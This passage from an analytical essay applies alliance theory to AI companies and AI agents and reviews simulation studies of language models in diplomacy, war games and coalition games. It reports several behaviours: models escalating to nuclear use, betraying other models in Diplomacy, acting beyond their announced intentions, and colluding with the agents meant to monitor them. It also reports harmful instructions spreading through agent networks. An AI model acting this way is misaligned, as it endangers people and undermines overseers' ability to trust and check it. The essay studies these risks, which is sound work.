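| 10 | 0.09 | 91% | 90% |

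The percentages depend on the assumptions and are not forecasts, but the comparison illustrates two of the paper's findings, that the danger can increase when there are more teams and when teams know one another's capabilities. The second finding is a problem for MAIM, which depends on rivals watching each other's projects closely. It does not rule out openness about safety methods, because the model concerns information about who is ahead.

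Race risk and entanglement need different remedies. An agreement between Washington and Beijing on precautions could make the race safer without changing who would fight for Taiwan, and new chip plants could reduce American dependence on Taiwan without slowing the race. But losing an ally could make the race more dangerous. In the example, if a blockade cut the leader's capability from 0.8 to 0.6, its lead would shrink from 0.3 to 0.1, and the risk of disaster would rise from 70% to 90%.

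## Coalitions among many AI developers and AI agents

Unlike the racing teams in that model, most companies that build advanced AI depend heavily on partners. OpenAI has relied on Microsoft for money and computing power since 2019, and Anthropic has relied on Amazon and Google since 2023. This section considers two kinds of leading AI actor, first these companies and then AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions with little human help. Applying the theory to either is again an inference.

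### Why commercial rivalry is not war

AI companies are few and nearly equal, but that is the only one of the four conditions for the argument about allies that they clearly meet. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that only well-resourced organizations can pay for cutting-edge models, which keeps the number of developers small, though newer developers have produced some very good models more cheaply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have built most of the recent leading models, with Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies behind them. The lead can change quickly. Between 18 November and 11 December 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that set records on some widely used tests.

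Unlike states, companies have an authority above them. A developer can sue a cloud supplier that breaks a contract, and a regulator can block a merger. A company that falls behind loses customers and may go bankrupt, but nobody occupies its territory, and its staff can find other jobs, often with the rival that overtook it. No company therefore has to fight for its partner, as a state may have to fight for an ally.

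Companies can pool capability, with developers supplying models and cloud companies supplying data centres. But cloud companies often supply rival developers too. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud supplier. Two weeks later Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI. Such deals give each developer alternatives, which in Glenn Snyder's account makes it less dependent on any one partner. They do less to reduce dependence on chip supply, because most cloud companies need the same manufacturer, TSMC.

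Suppliers can depend on developers too. In January 2026 Microsoft reported that about 45% of its backlog of commercial contracts came from OpenAI. A supplier that depends this much on a developer has a reason to keep supporting it even when it takes risks, because the developer's failure would hurt the supplier too. This seems to be a mild commercial version of being tied to a reckless ally. Companies can also pass the buck. If every developer could use the results of an expensive safety test, each would have a reason to let another pay for it.

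### Learning agents that could not form alliances

AI agents could meet the theory's conditions more closely than companies do, because they may act before any owner or court can step in. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) tested whether agents that learn by trial and error form alliances at all. In the main game, each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. Whoever ends with the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first share it.

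A simplified version shows the difficulty. Each player has one chip, and the third player always throws its chip away. If the other two do the same, all three tie and get a third of the prize each. If they exchange chips, they get half each and the third player gets nothing. But if one gives its chip and the other throws its own away, the one that received a chip takes the whole prize. Each therefore does better by throwing its chip away, whatever the other does, although both would gain from an exchange.

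Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma. They generated 1,000 random three-player games with two actions per player, and had one player follow a fixed policy. In 54% of the games, at least one such policy left the other two players in an alliance dilemma.

Three agents that each learned independently soon stopped giving chips, and every game ended in a three-way draw. When the researchers replaced one agent with a program that copied another's behaviour, the copied agent learned to give chips. The agents could thus learn to cooperate with a reliable partner but not establish a partnership by themselves.

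The researchers then let agents offer each other contracts. Each offer named a partner and an action for each side, and if two offers matched, the game forced both agents to comply. When only two of the three agents could make contracts, they regularly shared the prize and left the third with nothing. When all three could, they competed to sign them. In another version, an agent had six turns to keep its promise and was penalized if it failed. Agents at first learned that signing nothing was the safest way to avoid a penalty, so alliances formed only after the researchers made them sign some contracts during training.

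This result fits Wagner's model of three powers, in which the victim survives because its attackers cannot trust each other. Contracts removed that protection, so better tools for making binding promises could help AI agents form alliances but endanger any agent left out. But the chip game has no wars, so it cannot show whether an agent would fight for its partner.

### Language models as allies

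Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human diplomacy, so they do not have to discover alliances from scratch. In *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) used them to simulate the crisis of July 1914. Eight agents played Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia, Serbia, the Ottoman Empire and the United States. Each received a profile of its country's leadership, forces, resources, history, policies and public mood. The profiles used disguised names to make it harder for a model to repeat the real events. In each round the agents could wait, send messages, mobilize, declare war, or propose an alliance, a peace agreement or a treaty of non-intervention.

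With GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, the war spread in all seven runs. Austria-Hungary fought Serbia and Russia, and Germany fought Russia. France and Germany went to war in five runs, and Britain and Germany in one. The United States signed at least one non-intervention treaty in every run. In one run Britain accepted such a treaty with Austria-Hungary and then broke it to help France. Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Claude-2, often formed alliances that made no strategic sense.

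The spread also depended on how the crisis began. Hua and colleagues ran three other openings three times each with GPT-4. When nothing happened at the start, the powers formed alliances and mobilized but did not fight. A clash between Austria-Hungary and Russia led to a general war in two runs, and a naval incident between Britain and Germany led to war in one. In that war, France joined Britain and Austria-Hungary joined Germany. Russia expressed support for Britain but signed non-intervention treaties with both sides.

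It is unclear whether the agents joined these wars because they depended on their allies. The researchers cut Germany's forces to about a third of their size and tripled France's. This should have changed how much each state needed its allies, but in the few such games they ran, Germany still entered the war in about the fourth round on average. Instructions had a much clearer effect. Agents told to be cautious declared no war in ten rounds, while agents told to be aggressive declared war in the first.

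Disguising the names also does little to stop a model from relying on memory, because it may still recognize 1914 from details such as a lost province rich in iron and a powerful island navy. Hua and colleagues tested for this by training GPT-3.5 on a false history in which the assassination did not lead to war. Its simulations still ended in a general war. But GPT-3.5 had chosen its enemies almost at random before this training, so the test is weak evidence about GPT-4.

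*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also simulated eight nations, with one model playing all eight in each simulation. Hammond and colleagues report that all five models in these simulations tended to escalate, and that arms races developed even when the nations began on neutral terms. These models are now several generations old.

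Some newer tests use Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the European powers before the First World War. An army usually cannot dislodge an equal one without another army's support, so players need allies, but the rules do not enforce promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a game in which Kimi-K2, a Chinese model playing France, ordered Italy to pull two armies back from the border or face invasion. The weaker model playing Italy complied, and France invaded anyway. In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and gave in to demands from OpenAI's o3, playing Russia, which later eliminated Turkey. These selected cases can't be used to estimate how often models betray each other, but they show that giving in to a stronger model does not reliably prevent an attack.

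In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In one scenario, a leader who backed down risked losing allies, but the allies were part of the background and made no decisions. Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack in a 16-turn game. GPT-5.2 and Claude went as far as using tactical nuclear weapons. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling.

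Payne takes this as evidence that the character of the players matters more than the structure of the situation, but each pairing played only one game, so chance could explain some of the difference. In another scenario, Claude justified escalating by warning that accepting its rival's gains would cause "cascade effects globally". American leaders once made a similar argument about small islands near Taiwan. No model chose any of the eight available concessions in any of the 21 games.

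GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. It lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one, mostly by escalating much further. Payne could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from other differences between the scenarios. But an ally's imminent defeat also creates a deadline, which suggests that an agent that seems restrained in a slow crisis may behave quite differently when its ally is about to fall.

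*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) studies how one ally pressures another, using an American attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark. A prompt that encouraged coercion raised one measure of escalation from 10.7% to 28.6%, and the effect appeared in more than one family of models. As in WarAgent, the wording of the prompt strongly affected how far the models escalated. According to the paper, contaminated data make its comparison between languages unreliable.

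### Two players and three

These experiments cannot show whether more players make war more likely, because none of them changed only the number of players. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) does so by comparing games with two and three players. In each period, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player are attacking while the others do nothing, peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while another player attacks. The players do not know how many periods there will be.

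Chupilkin ran 80 two-player games and 80 three-player games, 20 of each with each of four models. War broke out in 65% of the two-player games and 81% of the three-player games. It was more frequent in the three-player games for every model.

Some of the increase in war with three players comes from having one more player that might attack. With GPT-5 Mini, 25% of the two-player games stayed peaceful, as they would if each player independently held back half the time. Under the same assumption, all three players would hold back in only 12.5% of three-player games. The last column below applies this calculation to each model, using the war rates implied by Chupilkin's figures.

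| Model | War with two players | War with three players | Expected with three from counting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 88% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81% | 71% |

Having more players who could attack therefore explains about a third of the increase. The rest suggests that each player also became more willing to attack: 79 of 160 players attacked in the two-player games (49%), compared with 149 of 240 in the three-player games (62%). But most of this remaining increase comes from Sonnet, which went from no wars to six in 20 games, so it is weak evidence for a general claim about the number of players.

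The rules also make a third player more dangerous than it would usually be. An attack by one player gives the worst outcome to everyone who did nothing, so nobody can safely stand aside, help a victim or join an attacker. The game tests fear of being attacked, which may well grow with the number of players, but the players have no allies to depend on or restrain. Chupilkin also found that public messages reduced the rate of war between two players to 42.5%. The three-player games had no messages, so it is unknown whether messages would help three players as much.

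| Experiment | Players | Conduct towards allies | Number of players varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 3 | Agents formed alliances reliably only with contracts | No |
| Hua and colleagues | 8 | Many agents joined their allies' wars, and some stood aside | No |
| Rivera and colleagues | 8 | The main measure was escalation, not support for allies | No |
| *Democratizing Diplomacy* | 7 | Stronger models attacked neighbours that had given way | No |
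| Payne | 2 | Allies took no decisions | No |
| Chupilkin | 2 or 3 | There were no allies | Yes |

None of the six studies measured how often one agent could hold an ally back from war, so the theory's claim about restraint is untested for AI agents.

### What changes when the actors are software

Waltz focused on the number of great powers, but Hammond and colleagues focus more on how AI agents are connected. They warn that a gradual change in a network's connections can suddenly change how the whole network behaves. In one experiment they describe, a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents, in a number of steps that grew only logarithmically with the network's size. An alliance between agents could therefore expose its members to one another's failures even if none of them intended to fight.

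Cooperation among AI agents can also be dangerous. Hammond and colleagues distinguish conflict from collusion, in which agents cooperate when people need them to compete or check each other. Statesmen would usually welcome an understanding between rival blocs, but the owner of an AI agent would not want it to collude secretly with the agent that is supposed to monitor it.

Research on how language models choose teammates is only partly relevant here. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) assumes that an agent cares only about who belongs to its own coalition, not about how outsiders organize themselves. This assumption is sensible when agents with different skills share a task, but not in a conflict, where the strength of the opposing coalition also matters.

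AI agents differ from states in three ways that could affect how much they depend on allies. The claims below about these differences are mostly inferences from the general theory.

Agents can react much faster than governments. In July 1914 leaders had days to exchange proposals, and even that was too little. If an agent could lose its money or computer access within seconds, its partner would have to decide in advance whether to help, so the partner's promises would be less conditional. Speed could also help prevent a conflict. Hammond and colleagues note that reliable systems might consider more options than people can and judge their own uncertainty better. Defeat may do less harm to an agent than to a state, since its owner can restore it from a backup. The partner would then mainly need to keep a rival from seizing money, data or computing power.

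Copies of one model may act for several sides. In the earlier example of eight independent powers, each with a 5% chance of starting a war, the chance of at least one war was 34%. Eight copies that always made the same choice would start a war only 5% of the time, but all eight would then attack together. Real copies fall between these extremes. In Chupilkin's two-player games, both players used the same model, yet in 25 of the 52 wars only one of them attacked. Copies might predict each other more easily, and so find it easier to trust each other or collude. They could also share a flaw that made several allies fail at once, so each extra ally would add less security than one that failed independently.

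Agents also act on instructions from their owners. An order to support a partner in every dispute would work like Germany's blank cheque to Austria-Hungary, especially if no person reviewed it once a crisis began. An owner could instead restrain a partner by ordering the agent never to help it if it attacked first, and letting the partner see the instruction. The partner would be more likely to believe this than a warning made during the crisis. In 1888, Bismarck published the terms of Germany's alliance with Austria-Hungary for a similar purpose.

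Such an order would restrain a partner only if the agent followed it. In Payne's games, the models' actions matched their announced intentions only about 70% of the time on average, and at high levels of escalation Claude usually went further than it had announced. A partner might therefore doubt what an agent said it would do, although the announcements in these games were not instructions from an owner. Even if each agent serves its owner faithfully, owners with opposed interests can still come into conflict, as Hammond and colleagues point out.

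### An experiment on two and many powers

A better test would keep the number of agents the same and change how strength is divided among them. The earlier worlds of 220 units allow this, because each has four agents in two equally strong alliances. A world with two superpowers and two small allies has as many possible attackers as a world with four equal powers, which removes the counting problem in Chupilkin's comparison.

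The test would concern one agent, the stronger or equal partner of a reckless ally. Each game would run as follows:

1. Researchers give the four agents invented names, strengths and a mutual defence pact, with nothing that recalls a real war.
2. A scripted ally starts a quarrel with the other side, whose members also follow a script.
3. The tested agent can warn its ally, propose a settlement, join the war or stand aside.
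4. If the ally falls, its conqueror absorbs its strength. Joining the war saves the ally but costs the tested agent a fixed loss.

The number of powers and their self-sufficiency usually change together, so the experiment needs four worlds to separate the two. In one world, each of the four equal powers has a reserve that guarantees its survival even if its ally falls. The predictions below are for games in which attack is easy and an ally without help will probably be defeated.

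| World | Strengths on each side | If the number of powers decides | If self-sufficiency decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two superpowers with small allies | 100 + 10 | Stand aside | Stand aside |
| Two leaders with strong allies | 70 + 40 | Stand aside | Join |
| Four equal powers | 55 + 55 | Join | Join |
| Four equal powers with guaranteed survival | 55 + 55 | Join | Stand aside |

The second and fourth worlds can distinguish between the two explanations, which predict opposite behaviour there. Researchers should repeat all four worlds with defence strong enough that an ally would probably survive without help. If Christensen and Snyder's reasoning applies to AI agents, even the equal powers should then mostly stand aside. Researchers should also run games in which a language model plays the reckless ally, to measure how often a warning stops it from starting the quarrel.

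Half the games should describe the situation in words, because if the prompt gave the exact payoff of every choice, a decision to join might show only that the model could do the arithmetic. Messages, deadlines and instructions about caution should be the same in every world. Researchers would need about 140 games in each condition to reliably distinguish joining in 65% of games from joining in 80%. They should also use several models and mix copies with different models, because even many games with one model reveal little about the others.

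Such an experiment would be evidence about AI agents, not states. The results of Payne and of Hua and colleagues suggest that the agents' choices might depend more on the model or the prompt than on which of the four worlds they were in. If so, the number of powers would be a poor predictor of how AI agents treat their allies.
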